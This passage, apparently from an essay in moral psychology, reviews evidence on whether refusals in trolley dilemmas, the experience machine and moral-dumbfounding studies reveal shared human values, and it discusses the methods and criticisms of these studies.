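But people who doubted the plan could produce the same pattern without giving any weight to rights. Suppose they think that the bystanders will certainly die, but that the plan will save the others only with probability *p*. Killing 99 to save 100 is then expected to save more people than it kills only if *p* is above 0.99, so even slight doubt is a reason to refuse. Killing one to save two requires a probability above 0.5, as do all three versions with that ratio, and killing one to save 100 requires only a probability above 0.01. Researchers therefore can't distinguish a value with a threshold from doubt about the outcome by raising the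 number saved, unless they also ask people how likely they think each outcome is.

Another experiment suggests that people do pay some attention to the probabilities researchers give them. Participants considered whether Bob should set off a rocket to destroy a missile that would otherwise kill five people. In some versions the rocket would certainly kill one person, while in others it had a small chance of killing many, with the same expected number of deaths. Nelkin and colleagues found that this difference did not affect answers as long as the ratio of expected lives saved to expected lives lost stayed the same. If participants had ignored the stated probabilities, they should have found it worse to endanger many people than to kill one. People seem to use the stated facts but adjust them in light of their own beliefs.

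### Real shocks for mice

Disbelief should matter less if people can see the potential victims in front of them. For *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys* (2018), Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets led 192 students one at a time into a laboratory with two cages connected to an electroshock machine. One cage held five mice and the other held one. An experimenter said that the five would receive a very painful but non-lethal shock in 20 seconds unless the student pressed a button to redirect it to the single mouse. The machine delivered no shocks, as the students learned afterwards. Another 83 students read about the same situation and said whether they would press the button.

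Of the students who only read about the mice, 34 per cent said they would let the five be shocked, compared with 16 per cent who did so when they faced the real choice. So some people who refuse a sacrifice in a story would probably make it in reality, at least when the victims are mice.

Bostyn and colleagues also examined whether students' hypothetical answers predicted what they did. The students had rated ten sacrificial dilemmas, which the laboratory group did one or two weeks before seeing the mice. Those who approved more of sacrifice in these dilemmas were more likely to say they would press the button in the hypothetical mouse case (an odds ratio of 2.14, where 1 means no link). In the real case, the link was weaker (1.35) and not statistically significant. But students who approved more of sacrifice felt less doubt and discomfort about their real choice. Among students who pressed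 the button, those who approved more of sacrifice also pressed it sooner.

People with stronger psychopathic traits were more approving of sacrifice in the ten dilemmas, as earlier studies had found, but they were no more likely to press the real button. This suggests that someone who accepts a sacrifice in a hypothetical dilemma may be less troubled by imagined harm than other people, and does not necessarily care more about the greater good.

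Bostyn and colleagues suggest that virtue signalling may explain why people refuse more often on paper, since a hypothetical refusal lets them appear unwilling to do harm without any mouse suffering as a result. That is possible, but the experimenter stayed in the room during the real choice, so students who wanted to look good had an audience there too. For signalling to explain the difference, they would have to think that refusing looked good in a questionnaire but bad in the laboratory. Bostyn and colleagues also suggest that people who have never faced such a choice misjudge what they would do.

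The students also had doubts about the real choice. Afterwards, they said they had been, on average, 55 per cent sure that no mouse would receive a shock, although only 12 had been certain. This doubt is less of a problem than doubt about the large person's body. Any chance that the machine was fake applied to both cages, so pressing the button still reduced the expected number of shocks. Excluding the 12 students who had been certain did not change the results.

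### What the mouse study can establish

The most important criticism is of the claim that hypothetical judgements fail to predict real ones. Evans and Brandt (2019) point out that a link can be significant in one group and not in another even when the two links don't reliably differ. When they compared the links directly, they found no significant difference. They add that the study had only a 46 per cent chance of detecting a medium-sized difference. Their analysis did confirm that students sacrificed the single mouse more often when the choice was real.

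In their reply, Bostyn and Roets (2019) accept the statistical point and agree that the comparison was badly underpowered. They maintain that hypothetical dilemmas were a poor guide to behaviour in the real case, where the sample was large enough to detect a link as strong as the one in the hypothetical group. Any link with real behaviour was therefore probably modest, but the study cannot show whether it was weaker than the link with the hypothetical mouse case.

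Other critics question whether predicting behaviour is the right test. According to Bostyn and Roets, Dillon Plunkett and Joshua Greene think trolley dilemmas are for studying processes within people, such as whatever makes the same person accept Switch and reject Footbridge, and not necessarily for predicting who will do what. Colman, Gold and Pulford (2019) note that people may consider more than what is permissible when they act. For example, someone can believe he should redirect the shock and still be unable to press the button.

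This second point matters for the question of shared values because people often fail to do what they judge best. A mismatch between judgement and action could come from weakness, fear or haste, with the value unchanged. The mouse study mostly compared people's actions with what other people said they *would* do, and participants were not asked which choice they thought was right.

### Real shocks for people

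*Beyond Hypotheticals* (Bostyn, Gouwy and colleagues, 2024) replaced the mice with human volunteers who were working with the researchers, and used real shocks. Its 438 participants decided whether two volunteers would receive a painful shock or a third would receive it instead. In one version, a participant who wanted to spare the two had to walk up to the third, look them in the eye and press a button on their shoulder, as Bostyn explains in *What a real-life ‘trolley problem’ reveals about morality*.

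This time, people's answers to hypothetical dilemmas two weeks earlier did predict their real choice. *Beyond Hypothetical Trolleys*, the expanded version of the research, covers 794 participants in two studies and describes the prediction as moderate, while Bostyn calls the connection "only very modest". A person's hypothetical answers seem to provide some information about what they will do, but not enough to predict it with confidence.

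Having to act up close rather than from a distance did not significantly affect participants' choices. In hypothetical dilemmas, people tend to judge harm more harshly when it involves physical contact. Contact may matter less in reality than in imagination, or people's dislike of pushing someone to his death may not extend to pressing a button that delivers a brief shock.

Participants then watched the volunteers receive the shocks and had to choose again. About a third switched, mostly to spread the pain more evenly. These switches could reflect a stable value, because a person who believes in sharing burdens has a good reason to choose differently once someone has already suffered.

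The participants' explanations also show how little we learn from a refusal alone. Some refused because they would not actively harm anyone. One did not want to be responsible for choosing the victim, saying that fate had decided where people sat. Others felt that the single volunteer was worse off because the two at least had each other. They may have been minimising suffering, using a fact that the researchers had not thought of as part of the dilemma. Counting only the choices would put all of these people in the same category.

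### Choices about money, years later

Dickinson (2026), in *Consequential Ethical Dilemmas*, used trolley dilemmas that put other people's money at stake instead of their lives. He recruited 301 participants who had answered hypothetical trolley dilemmas four to five years earlier. Each saw 15 pictures of a trolley about to destroy the one-dollar bonuses of up to five other participants, and chose whether to divert it to a side track with up to five bonuses on it. One of the 15 choices could count for real, and some participants did lose their bonus.

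When participants faced real choices long afterwards, those whose hypothetical choices had always minimised deaths were about 13 percentage points more likely than others to minimise losses in every choice with unequal numbers. Some of what hypothetical questions measure evidently lasts, even though many people reverse a judgement about a dilemma within a week.

The evidence is weaker for sacrificial choices, in which there was money on both tracks, because the difference was only about 7 percentage points and was not statistically significant at the usual threshold. Some of the other scenarios had no money on one of the tracks, so an attentive person had no reason to hesitate. The earlier answers may therefore have partly predicted who reads carefully and reasons well, as well as who is willing to sacrifice one person's interests for others. Dickinson found that people who did better on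 a test of cognitive reflection, which measures whether people check a tempting but wrong answer, were also more likely to minimise the losses.

The task also offers some evidence about the bias towards leaving things alone. Participants reacted more strongly to extra bonuses on the side track, which were a reason not to pull the lever, than to extra bonuses on the main track, which were a reason to pull it. Dickinson attributes this to a status quo effect, but an objection to causing losses oneself would explain it equally well. Either way, it rarely determined what participants chose, since only about 5 per cent of them ever left the lever alone when pulling it would have saved more bonuses.

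Refusal was much more common in the trolley cases, where about a fifth of people rejected even Switch. A general reluctance to pull levers cannot explain that difference. People may accept trade-offs between strangers' dollars that they would reject between strangers' lives, as we would expect if many refusals express a value. But the two groups also differed in other ways, and choices about a one-dollar loss are weak evidence of how anyone would act on a real footbridge.

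### The dispute over invented cases

Some philosophers object to the scenarios themselves. In a commentary published in Derek Parfit's *On What Matters* (2011), Allen Wood argued that trolley cases leave out much of what we would need to know in real life, such as who is entitled to operate the switch. A railway has good reason to forbid bystanders to touch its switches, because people who interfere will often misjudge the situation. Someone may refuse to pull the lever in Switch because he has such a rule in mind, and the researcher may wrongly conclude that he is indifferent to the five.

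Psychologists have made related complaints. Christopher Bauman and colleagues argued in 2014 that trolley problems are unrealistic and that people often find them funny, so these problems may not prompt the thinking people use in serious moral situations. If Eric finds the scenario funny, his answer may be a poor guide to how he would respond to a real emergency.

Defenders reply that the scenarios are artificial on purpose, since real cases rarely differ in only one feature. Białek, Turpin and Fugelsang (2019) reject the assumption that we can learn little from unlikely scenarios. According to Bostyn and Roets, Białek and colleagues point out that most of us will never face a trolley-like choice but will judge people who do. Hypothetical cases are well suited to studying such judgements, since we usually learn about other people's choices from descriptions too.

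This is a good defence of using invented cases, but it does not show that every stipulation succeeds. A chemist can check with a thermometer that the temperature stayed fixed, but a philosopher who writes that the body will certainly stop the boxcar can find out whether her readers believe it only by asking them. When they don't, the two cases she compares differ in more than the feature she meant to isolate.

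It is also hard to generalise from a single comparison. Shelly Kagan argued in *The Additive Fallacy* (1988) that a feature may make a moral difference in one pair of cases and none in another, because its importance can depend on what else is present. A push might matter a great deal when it uses someone as a means, but hardly at all when it moves him out of danger. If so, we could not use even a perfectly controlled trolley case to give pushing a fixed weight that applies in every other situation.

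The philosopher Edouard Machery goes further in *Philosophy Within Its Proper Bounds* (2017), arguing that we should suspend judgement about most of the cases philosophers use. These cases are often unusual, and they separate features that normally go together. For example, pushing someone off a bridge is normally violent, illegal and bad for everyone involved, but in Footbridge it saves lives. Our habits of judgement developed where violence and bad results usually coincide, so we have little reason to trust them when a story separates the two. Vivid but irrelevant details may also sway us. Machery supports this with experiments in which people's verdicts vary with their background or with how a researcher presents the case.

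His argument does not lead to general scepticism about moral judgement, because most everyday judgements concern familiar situations. But it is hard to decide which cases are unusual enough to distrust. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong's participants reversed their verdicts on the poisonous gas case much more often than on the surgeon case, although few people have experience of either. We therefore cannot predict from strangeness alone which verdicts will be stable, and a stable verdict could still be wrong.

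Suspending judgement is also a less obvious response when we want to know what people value than when we want to find the right moral theory. We can still learn what a person cares about from a mistaken verdict, as long as we know what she took the facts to be. We should keep Eric's answer even though Footbridge is strange, but ask him whether he thinks the push would work, and see whether he still refuses when he believes it would.

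The strength of the evidence for shared values therefore depends on the kind of case. Barrett and colleagues' stories about theft and hitting require few strange assumptions, so Machery's doubts barely affect them. Those doubts affect the universal order of Switch, Loop and Footbridge much more, because nobody asked the 70,000 participants whether they believed a human body could stop a boxcar.

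## What does refusing the experience machine show?

Hedonism about well-being holds that only pleasure and pain make a life better or worse for the person living it. If people everywhere cared only about pleasure and pain in their own lives, humans would share at least a very simple idea of a good life. The best-known evidence that they don't is that many people say they would refuse the experience machine, a hypothetical device that would simulate a more pleasant life for them.

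In *The Experience Machine*, the philosopher Robert Nozick (1974) imagines neuropsychologists who can stimulate your brain so that you seem to be writing a great novel or making a friend while you float in a tank. You choose two years of experiences from a large library, then come out briefly to choose the next two. In the tank, you believe that everything is really happening. Other people can plug in too, so nobody needs you to stay out. Setting aside who would service the machines, Nozick asks whether you would plug in.

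Nozick expected most people to refuse, and inferred that something matters to us besides how our lives feel from the inside. He suggested three reasons we might refuse. We want to do things, not just experience doing them. We want to be a certain sort of person, but there is no answer to whether someone who has spent years in a tank is brave or kind. We may want contact with a reality deeper than anything people can make. In 1989 he rewrote the case so that the choice was for life.

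Weijers and Nicholls (2018) set out the argument against hedonism as two inferences to the best explanation. The first is that people refuse the machine because reality matters to them for its own sake. The second is that reality matters to nearly everyone because it is good for them. Only the first is about what people value. Someone could accept it and reject the second, because most people might care about something that does them no good.

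### How many people refuse, and why

In *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, Weijers (2014) gave Nozick's 1974 scenario to 79 first-year students, and 66 of them (84 per cent) preferred reality. Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven used a shorter version in 2018, and 71 per cent refused the machine, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine*.

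Many of these people rejected a different offer from the one Nozick described, much as readers of Footbridge may doubt that a body can stop a boxcar. About a third of the students who refused in Weijers' study gave reasons that conflicted with Nozick's stipulations, such as a worry that the machine would malfunction. Weijers thought that another 10 per cent had been misled by their imaginations, including some who called the machine scary or unnatural. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy fairly objects that the machine's artificiality is one of Nozick's own reasons for refusing. Even if we exclude both groups, about 37 refusers remain, compared with 13 students who would plug in. Some of those 13 may also have misread the offer.

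A hedonist could also say that people refuse because the thought of plugging in is unpleasant. Nozick told readers to ignore a few moments of distress, but brief distress can still affect people's choices, as when they put off going to the dentist. Such distress probably explains some refusals, though nobody has shown that it explains most of them.

### Status quo bias and the reversal test

People may refuse Nozick's offer because of status quo bias, since choosing reality also means keeping the life they already have. *The Reversal Test* (Bostrom and Ord, 2006) defines this bias as an irrational preference for an option because it preserves the current state of affairs.

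One of their examples is a survey of electricity customers in California. Some customers had a reliable supply, and others had a cheaper but less reliable one. Researchers offered both groups the same six combinations of price and reliability. About 60 per cent of the first group chose what they already had. So did about 58 per cent of the second group, though they are unlikely to have come to like power cuts. Only about 6 per cent of each group chose what the other group had.

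Bostrom and Ord propose a test for this bias. Suppose someone thinks that raising human intelligence would have bad consequences overall. We then ask her whether lowering it would be good. If she thinks that would be bad too, she has to explain why the present level is about the best one. She may have a good explanation, so the test does not prove that she is biased.

Nozick's choice is harder to test in this way because its options are two kinds of life rather than different amounts of one thing. Philosophers have instead asked people to imagine that they are already in the machine. If people refuse to plug in only because they value reality, they should also want to unplug.

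### Learning that you are already in the machine

In *If you like it, does it matter if it's real?*, De Brigard (2010) told students that they had spent their whole lives in an experience machine and asked whether they wanted to leave. The scenario had four versions, which differed in what students learned about life outside. The Chronicle of Higher Education reports the results for three versions, and Weijers gives a figure for the fourth.

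| What the students learned about life outside | Chose reality |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 54% |
| It is not at all like the life they know | 41% |
| They are prisoners in a maximum-security prison | 13% |
| They are multimillionaire artists in Monaco | 50% |

In the first version, about half the students chose to leave the machine. Only 13 per cent chose to leave in the prison version, but that is a less fair comparison, because Nozick had already said that he was not asking whether the machine was better than a terrible life. Writers sometimes cite only the 13 per cent, which makes it seem as if hardly anyone wanted to leave.

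We can roughly reconcile this result with Weijers' 84 per cent by supposing that some people always choose reality, some always choose the machine, and the rest keep whichever life they have. The 16 per cent who would plug in to Nozick's machine are then the people who always choose the machine. The 54 per cent who would leave De Brigard's always choose reality, and the remaining 30 per cent keep what they have. On these figures, attachment to the status quo has a large effect, but most people who refuse Nozick's offer would also leave the machine if they were already in it.

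This calculation is only an illustration. The two studies used different students, and De Brigard had just 24 for each version, so the true figure for the first could easily be anywhere from 35 to 72 per cent. His students also didn't have to give up a life of bliss to choose reality, because the machine had only given them the lives they already knew.

Half the students chose to stay in the machine in the Monaco version. Neither a desire for pleasure nor a desire for reality explains that choice, since leaving would bring contact with reality and, presumably, more pleasure. Their answers are therefore evidence that people want to keep the lives they have, but not that people care only about pleasure.

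De Brigard concluded that we shouldn't treat refusals of Nozick's machine as evidence that people value being in touch with reality. In *Reality Doesn't Matter* (2025), he also points to risk aversion. He is right that both could make people refuse. But neither can explain why about half the students in the first version gave up the only life they knew for one they knew nothing about. A few may have been curious, but the obvious explanation is that many of them cared whether their lives were real.

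### Is wanting to keep your family a bias?

Basil Smith objected in 2011 that people who left De Brigard's machine would lose their existing relationships. Wanting to keep those relationships is a reason to stay, so people who stay may not be irrationally attached to the status quo. In Smith's version, which emphasised having to start life again in reality, 71 per cent chose to stay.

A story in *Intuitive Biases in Judgments about Thought Experiments* (Weijers, 2013) shows the difficulty. You learn that you are in a machine and take a pill that returns you to reality. Reality is slightly duller, and nearly all your friends and family are either in machines or don't exist. Your father is there, but he isn't the man you know as Dad. You then choose whether to go back to the machine. Weijers says that far more people choose the machine here than in Nozick's case, and he attributes this to status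 quo bias. But anyone who loves their family has an obvious reason to go back.

In one experiment, students received either a mug or a chocolate bar and could swap it for the other. About 90 per cent kept what they had. Bostrom and Ord concede that students given mugs may have become attached to them, which need not be irrational. They set such attachments aside because they are interested in ethical judgements about consequences. Nozick asks which life is best for you, so your attachments are harder to set aside.

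Weijers (2018), in *Experience Machine Experiments*, tested how much relationships matter. He asked 140 Americans whether they should accept a permanent place in a machine where they would meet enhanced versions of their favourite people, but nobody real. He told them to ignore the effects on others, and 42 per cent said they should accept. He told another 101 people that all their family and friends had already entered their own machines and would be out of reach either way, and 68 per cent of this group said they should accept.

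Weijers infers that reality loses about half its appeal when the people you love are no longer in it. The people who changed the result may still have valued something besides experience. The machine offered them delightful company in both versions, and a hedonist has no reason to prefer a real sister to a more entertaining copy who seems just as real. If people refuse the machine because their real sister is outside, they value something it cannot provide. Some may have refused out of duty to their families despite the instructions, but that would also be a concern for something besides their own pleasure. Nozick wrote in 1989 that we want a connection to a reality we share with other people.

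De Brigard's students may instead have been attached to a particular life. The friends they would have kept by staying in the machine might never have existed, so wanting to return to them would be loyalty to that life rather than a desire for contact with reality or simply for pleasure.

### Choosing for a stranger

De Brigard's scenarios make the machine the status quo, so status quo bias can still affect the answers. Weijers (2014) tried to make neither option the status quo by asking about a stranger called Boris, who has spent half his life in a machine and half in reality without noticing the switches. Nearly all his most enjoyable experiences were in the machine, and he must now choose one of the two permanently. Participants had to say what was best for Boris, ignoring his family and friends. About 55 per cent chose the machine, compared with 16 per cent for Nozick's original scenario.

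Weijers later divided this shift of about 40 percentage points into three parts. Rewriting Nozick's scenario to reduce distractions accounted for 16 points. Asking about a stranger instead of the participant added 12, and giving the stranger a past divided between the machine and reality added another 12. In an earlier version of the experiment, 60 per cent chose the machine for a stranger with a divided past and 48 per cent for one without, also a 12-point difference. So the divided past, the change aimed most directly at status quo bias, explains less than a third of the total shift.

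Even those 12 points may not all come from status quo bias. Readers learn from Boris's history that reality has treated him badly, which gives them a new reason to recommend the machine. They are also advising a stranger, and someone who would refuse the machine herself may tell Boris to accept it because she doesn't know whether he cares about reality but can be fairly sure that he likes enjoying himself.

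### When both lives are equally happy

Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, argues that Weijers' results do not undermine the case against hedonism. In Weijers' scenario, the machine would make Boris much happier than reality would, so someone could value both reality and pleasure and still recommend the machine.

Suppose Fay thinks living in reality is worth 2 points and George thinks it is worth 6, and both add these points to a score for pleasure. If the machine offers 4 more points of pleasure, Fay will choose the machine and George will choose reality. If the two lives are equally pleasant, both will choose reality. Neither is a hedonist, but Weijers' question would make Fay look like one.

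Rowland therefore gave 81 people a new version in which Boris would be equally happy in the machine and in reality. Seventy-three, or 90 per cent, said he should choose reality. Of the eight who chose the machine, seven gave explanations showing they had ticked the wrong box or thought the machine would be safer or more pleasant. De Brigard's results also fit Rowland's view, since many more students chose to leave the machine for Monaco than for prison, although both were equally real.

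The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls it a serious mistake that Rowland's study did not let participants answer that the two lives were equally good. Hedonists had to pick one, and many may have picked reality. But Rowland also asked participants to explain their choices. Of the 73 who chose reality, only one said that it made no difference, and most wrote that reality mattered in itself. Indifferent participants should also have been about as likely to choose the machine as reality.

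Weijers and Nicholls raise a better objection, which they call the freebie problem. When the two lives are equally happy, even someone who is 95 per cent sure that only experience matters should choose reality, because she loses nothing if she is right and gains something if she is wrong. Her choice would show only that she is not certain of hedonism. This is a good reason not to infer from Rowland's 90 per cent that people value reality highly. But most participants said reality mattered in itself, so it seems unlikely that many were hedging between theories of well-being. The result is better evidence that people value reality at all than of how much they value it.

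People may also prefer the real life because it does some good in the world. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer make this objection to a similar comparison by Roger Crisp, in which two lives feel the same but only one includes real discoveries and a real novel. Rowland told participants to ignore the effects on others, but they may not have managed to, since some people in the other studies refused because of responsibilities that Nozick had told them to disregard.

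### A pill instead of a machine

Hindriks and Douven replaced the machine with a pill that gives people pleasant experiences. The share accepting the offer rose from 29 to 53 per cent. A pill is more familiar than a tank, so the rise could mean that strange technology puts some people off.

But the pill also leaves people in touch with the world. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, someone who takes it still perceives her surroundings and only feels better about them. If people value contact with reality, more of them should accept the pill than the machine. Nozick would therefore have predicted the change in answers, though people sometimes cite it against him. To separate the two explanations, we would need a pill that produced the same illusions as the tank.

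Nearly half the participants still refused the pill. Some of them may have wanted their feelings to suit their circumstances. A woman who feels cheerful at her brother's funeral knows that he has died, but many people would not want to feel as she does.

### Are philosophers more consistent?

Weijers gave each participant only one scenario, so his results can't show whether a person would contradict herself across scenarios. In 2018, Guido Löhr gave philosophers several versions of the scenario, partly to check whether training makes people better at judging them. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosophers' answers were inconsistent, and only slightly more consistent than those of people without training.

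Philosophers were no better than other respondents at accepting the thought experiment's stipulations. Among those who chose reality, 46 per cent of the philosophers and 39 per cent of the others gave reasons that Löhr classed as failures to imagine the case properly. One philosopher, for example, answered that his girlfriend would be sad. This fits the order effects that Schwitzgebel and Cushman found among philosophers judging trolley cases. We therefore can't dismiss the surveys by saying that experts would have understood the question.

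### How much do people disagree about reality?

The shifts in people's answers show that refusals have several causes, including doubts about the machine, attachment to a familiar life and concern for other people. Removing one cause can reduce refusals, but that doesn't show that the others were absent. If a man turns down a job because it pays badly and is far from his family, a higher salary may change his mind, but he could still care about living near them.

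The remaining disagreement seems to be more about how much reality matters than about whether it matters at all. Almost everyone in Rowland's study chose reality when it meant giving up nothing. In Weijers' study, where Boris would have to give up a good deal of pleasure for it, people were almost evenly divided. Fay and George would behave this way. But the studies used different participants, so no one was asked both questions. Some of those who chose reality for Boris may also have doubted that the machine would make him happier.

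Differences in weights could reflect people's circumstances. In Weijers' 2018 survey, participants who were interested in virtual reality or had felt depressed in the past week were more likely to say they should enter the machine. Weijers warned that he had tested many characteristics without correcting for the number of comparisons, so some of these links may be due to chance. If the link with depression is real, depressed people may care less about reality, or they may care as much as anyone and have more to gain from the machine.

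Weijers and Nicholls suggest a better way to measure the trade-off. Participants would read about two people, one very happy in a machine and one slightly happy in reality, and rate from 1 to 10 how good each life was for the person living it. Both lives would be very different from the participants' own, so neither would be their status quo, and participants could give both the same score. If researchers also varied how happy the person in the machine was, they could estimate how much pleasure each participant would trade for reality.

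None of this yet shows that people everywhere value contact with reality. Smith complained that the early surveys relied on students at English-speaking universities. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that researchers who only want to challenge philosophers' use of intuitions don't need a representative sample of humanity. That is fair, but a claim about shared human values does need one. A 2021 study by Inglis at a Chinese university asked participants to consider a future in which every sentient being is connected to a machine that produces pure pleasure without any simulated world. Only 5.3 per cent thought it a good future that we should desire to achieve, which suggests that rejecting a life of nothing but pleasure is not peculiar to the West. But Inglis asked about everyone's future, not one person's well-being, and participants may simply have found such a life boring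 or disgusting.

Even if nearly all humans give reality some weight, they could still disagree about important choices, as Fay and George do about whether Boris should enter the machine.

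## How should refusals without reasons be understood?

Most people who refuse the experience machine can say why, even if some of their reasons conflict with Nozick's stipulations. Other refusals come with no reason, or with one that doesn't seem to fit the case. Some people condemn an act but can't say what is wrong with it. Others won't discuss how much of one good they would give up for another, or won't imagine, even in a story, that a wicked act is right. Any of these refusals could express a deeply held value, but there are other explanations.

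### Julie and Mark

In *Moral dumbfounding*, Björklund, Haidt and Murphy (2000) interviewed about 30 American students about acts that seem wrong but apparently harm nobody. In the most famous story, Julie and Mark, a sister and brother, have sex once while travelling together in France. She takes birth control pills and he uses a condom. They enjoy it, decide not to do it again, keep it secret and feel closer as a result.

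At first, 20 per cent of the students thought this was OK. The interviewer then argued with the others. If they mentioned inbreeding, the interviewer could point to the contraception, and if they predicted emotional damage, the story ruled that out too. By the end, 32 per cent thought it was OK. Many of the others ran out of reasons but still said they just knew it was wrong. The researchers called this moral dumbfounding.

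Jonathan Haidt proposed that readers feel a flash of revulsion, know at once that the act is wrong, and only then look for reasons. If he is right, the reasons people give for a moral judgement may reveal little about what produced it.

### Did the students have reasons after all?

Royzman, Kim and Leeman (2015), in *The curious tale of Julie and Mark*, suspected that the students never accepted that the act was harmless. They asked 24 other students to rate how believable parts of the story were, from 0 to 100. These students believed that the siblings would keep their secret (an average of 83), but not that their relationship would be unharmed (25) or that there would be no bad consequences for them or those close to them (20). They were judging a different story from the one they were given, as readers of trolley cases do when they substitute their own probabilities.

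In a second study, 21 of 28 students condemned the act, and none who heard the counterarguments changed their verdict. Fifteen of the 21 chose an answer saying that they had no strong reason but felt it was wrong. Yet all 21 still believed that the act would have bad consequences, so they did have reasons. When the researchers pointed out this belief, most of the students they asked said they had felt pressure to stop citing harm, or thought they were supposed to assume there was none.

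Royzman and colleagues then looked for people who really had no reason to object. Of 53 students, 14 believed both that the act was harmless and that breaking a moral norm for fun is wrong only if it harms someone. Four of these 14 had condemned Julie and Mark, compared with about 32 of the other 39. In interviews, one of the four changed her verdict, one gave up the principle, one said he had only been reporting what society thinks, and one was dumbfounded.

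McHugh, McGann and colleagues, in *Reasons or rationalizations*, reply that agreeing with a reason a researcher offers doesn't show that a person's judgement rests on it. They would credit a participant with a reason only if the participant also mentions it unprompted and applies it consistently in other situations. By this stricter standard, between 17 and 19 per cent of participants were dumbfounded about Julie and Mark. They also object that Royzman's interviews pressured people to be consistent, which helped reduce four cases to one.

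Their point about causes is sound. The 53 students judged the siblings four weeks before reporting their beliefs about harm, so some may have come to expect harm because they already thought the act was wrong. But the original experiment was supposed to show people condemning an act they themselves had no reason to condemn, and Royzman's results suggest this is rare.

Readers can also accept every fact in the story and still blame Julie and Mark for taking a risk, because the siblings couldn't have known beforehand that nobody would be hurt. *A reason-based explanation for moral dumbfounding* (Stanley, Yin and Sinnott-Armstrong, 2019) compares them to a drunk driver who gets home safely. Using a milder version of the story about first cousins, Stanley and colleagues found that people who thought harm more likely also judged the act more wrong (a correlation of 0.64). Drawing attention to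 what might have gone wrong in such cases made people's judgements harsher.

### Dumbfounding outside the West

The early studies used Western participants. *Just wrong?* (McHugh, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) tested students in China, educated adults in India, and a mixed group mainly from the Middle East and North Africa. After three counterarguments, participants could say that nothing was wrong, that the act was wrong and they had a valid reason, or that it was wrong but they couldn't think of a reason. The table gives the percentage who chose the last answer. In the Heinz scenario, a man steals a drug to save his wife.

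| | China | India | Mainly Middle East and North Africa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing someone off a bridge to save five | 21% | 26% | 19% |
| Heinz | 19% | 11% | 12% |
| Incest between siblings | 17% | 18% | not asked |
| Eating flesh from a corpse due for disposal | 31% | 24% | not asked |
| Chose this answer for at least one of four stories | 50% | 49% | 39% |

In place of the two more offensive stories, the third group judged a broken promise and a family that eats its dead dog. In a second Chinese sample, 38 per cent gave the dumbfounded answer about the corpse.

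These results suggest that people in many places sometimes condemn an act without being able to defend their view, but they don't show that those people have no reason. Anyone who thinks Heinz acted wrongly has an obvious reason, that he stole, yet over a tenth of each group said they couldn't think of any. Some had probably thought of it but felt that the counterarguments had defeated it. The measured rate of dumbfounding also depends on how researchers define it. In *Searching for moral dumbfounding* (2017), McHugh and colleagues report rates of 20 and 16 per cent in two computer-based studies, which rise to 32 and 24 per cent if declarations such as "it's just wrong" also count.

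People may lack reasons because they have never needed them. *Moral Judgment as Categorization (MJAC)* suggests that people learn taboo acts are wrong from hearing others express disgust and change the subject. In 2016, a committee of the Scottish Parliament took less than a minute to reject a petition to legalise incest between consenting adults, and did not discuss the arguments. Someone who grows up with such reactions may never hear why incest is wrong, even if there are good reasons.

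It also matters which question people can't answer. Astuti and Bloch describe their Malagasy informants as dumbfounded because they couldn't explain how incest leads to catastrophe. But the informants did have a reason to condemn incest, since they believed it brings catastrophe. Similarly, most people who take antibiotics have a reason to take them but couldn't explain how they work.

### Refusing to put a price on something

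Other people know what they value but refuse to weigh it against anything else. In *The Psychology of the Unthinkable* (2000), Philip Tetlock and colleagues described a hospital administrator who could save a boy's life with a million-dollar operation or spend the money on other hospital needs. They call this a taboo trade-off because it sets something sacred against money. In another version, which they call a tragic trade-off, he had to choose which of two boys to save.

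Participants thought better of the administrator if he agonised over the tragic choice. But when he had to choose between a boy and money, they thought worse of him for taking a long time, even if he saved the boy. The outcome was the same as when he saved the boy quickly, so they must have been judging what his hesitation revealed about him.

Jonathan Baron and Mark Spranca studied similar refusals in *Protected Values* (1997). They define a protected value as one that people say they won't trade for any benefit, however great. For example, someone might say that no benefit could justify destroying a natural forest. People who held a protected value also tended to say that the amount of damage made no difference, so destroying a small forest was as bad as destroying a large one.

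Taken literally, a protected value has extreme implications. If a child's safety had absolute priority over money, parents could never drive farther to a cheaper supermarket with a child in the car, because each extra mile carries a tiny risk of a fatal crash. In *How Serious Are Expressions of Protected Values?* (2000), Baron and Sarah Leshner examined how literally people mean it when they call a value absolute. After trying to think of counterexamples, many participants no longer made that claim. Participants were also more willing to accept a trade-off when the harm was small or unlikely compared with the benefit.

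The question researchers ask can reverse the apparent effect of a protected value. Daniel Bartels and Douglas Medin (2007) asked people about opening a dam, which would save some species of fish but make others extinct. When the question drew attention to the harm from opening the dam, people with protected values seemed to care less than others about how many species were saved. When it drew attention to the overall benefit, they seemed to care more. Their concern for the fish was real, but whether it looked like an absolute rule or an interest in saving as many species as possible depended on the question.

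These results suggest that "never" often means "not for anything I can think of". Most participants in the war dilemma also compromised between groups of lives, even though many people call lives priceless. However, a refusal to discuss a price isn't necessarily confused or insincere. The philosopher Joseph Raz argued in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) that refusing to trade certain things for money is part of valuing them. A woman who would consider selling her friendship for the right sum doesn't value it as a friend does. A woman who would refuse any such offer can still sometimes choose a well-paid job that leaves less time for her friends.

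### Refusing to imagine that a wrong act is right

Readers of fiction show another kind of refusal. They will accept dragons and time travel, but not a sentence that the philosopher Kendall Walton invented, which says that Giselda did the right thing in killing her baby because it was a girl. They may conclude that the narrator is wicked, or that people in the story *believe* infanticide is right. In *The Puzzle of Imaginative Resistance* (2000), Tamar Gendler asked why authors have so much less authority over morality in their stories than over other facts.

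Gendler argued that readers are mostly unwilling, rather than unable, to imagine such things. They suspect that the author wants them to apply the moral claim outside the story, and they don't want to see real girls in that way. To show that impossibility alone can't explain the resistance, she wrote a story in which twelve both is and isn't the sum of two prime numbers, and argued that readers can go along with it.

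Other philosophers reply that we sometimes resist claims that have nothing to do with morality. In Stephen Yablo's example, a story describes a five-fingered maple leaf as oval. Readers have no reason to fear that accepting this would corrupt them, but they still balk, because an author who has fixed the leaf's shape can't then choose whether it counts as oval. Similarly, once it is fixed in Walton's story that Giselda killed her baby for being a girl, our own values determine whether she acted rightly.

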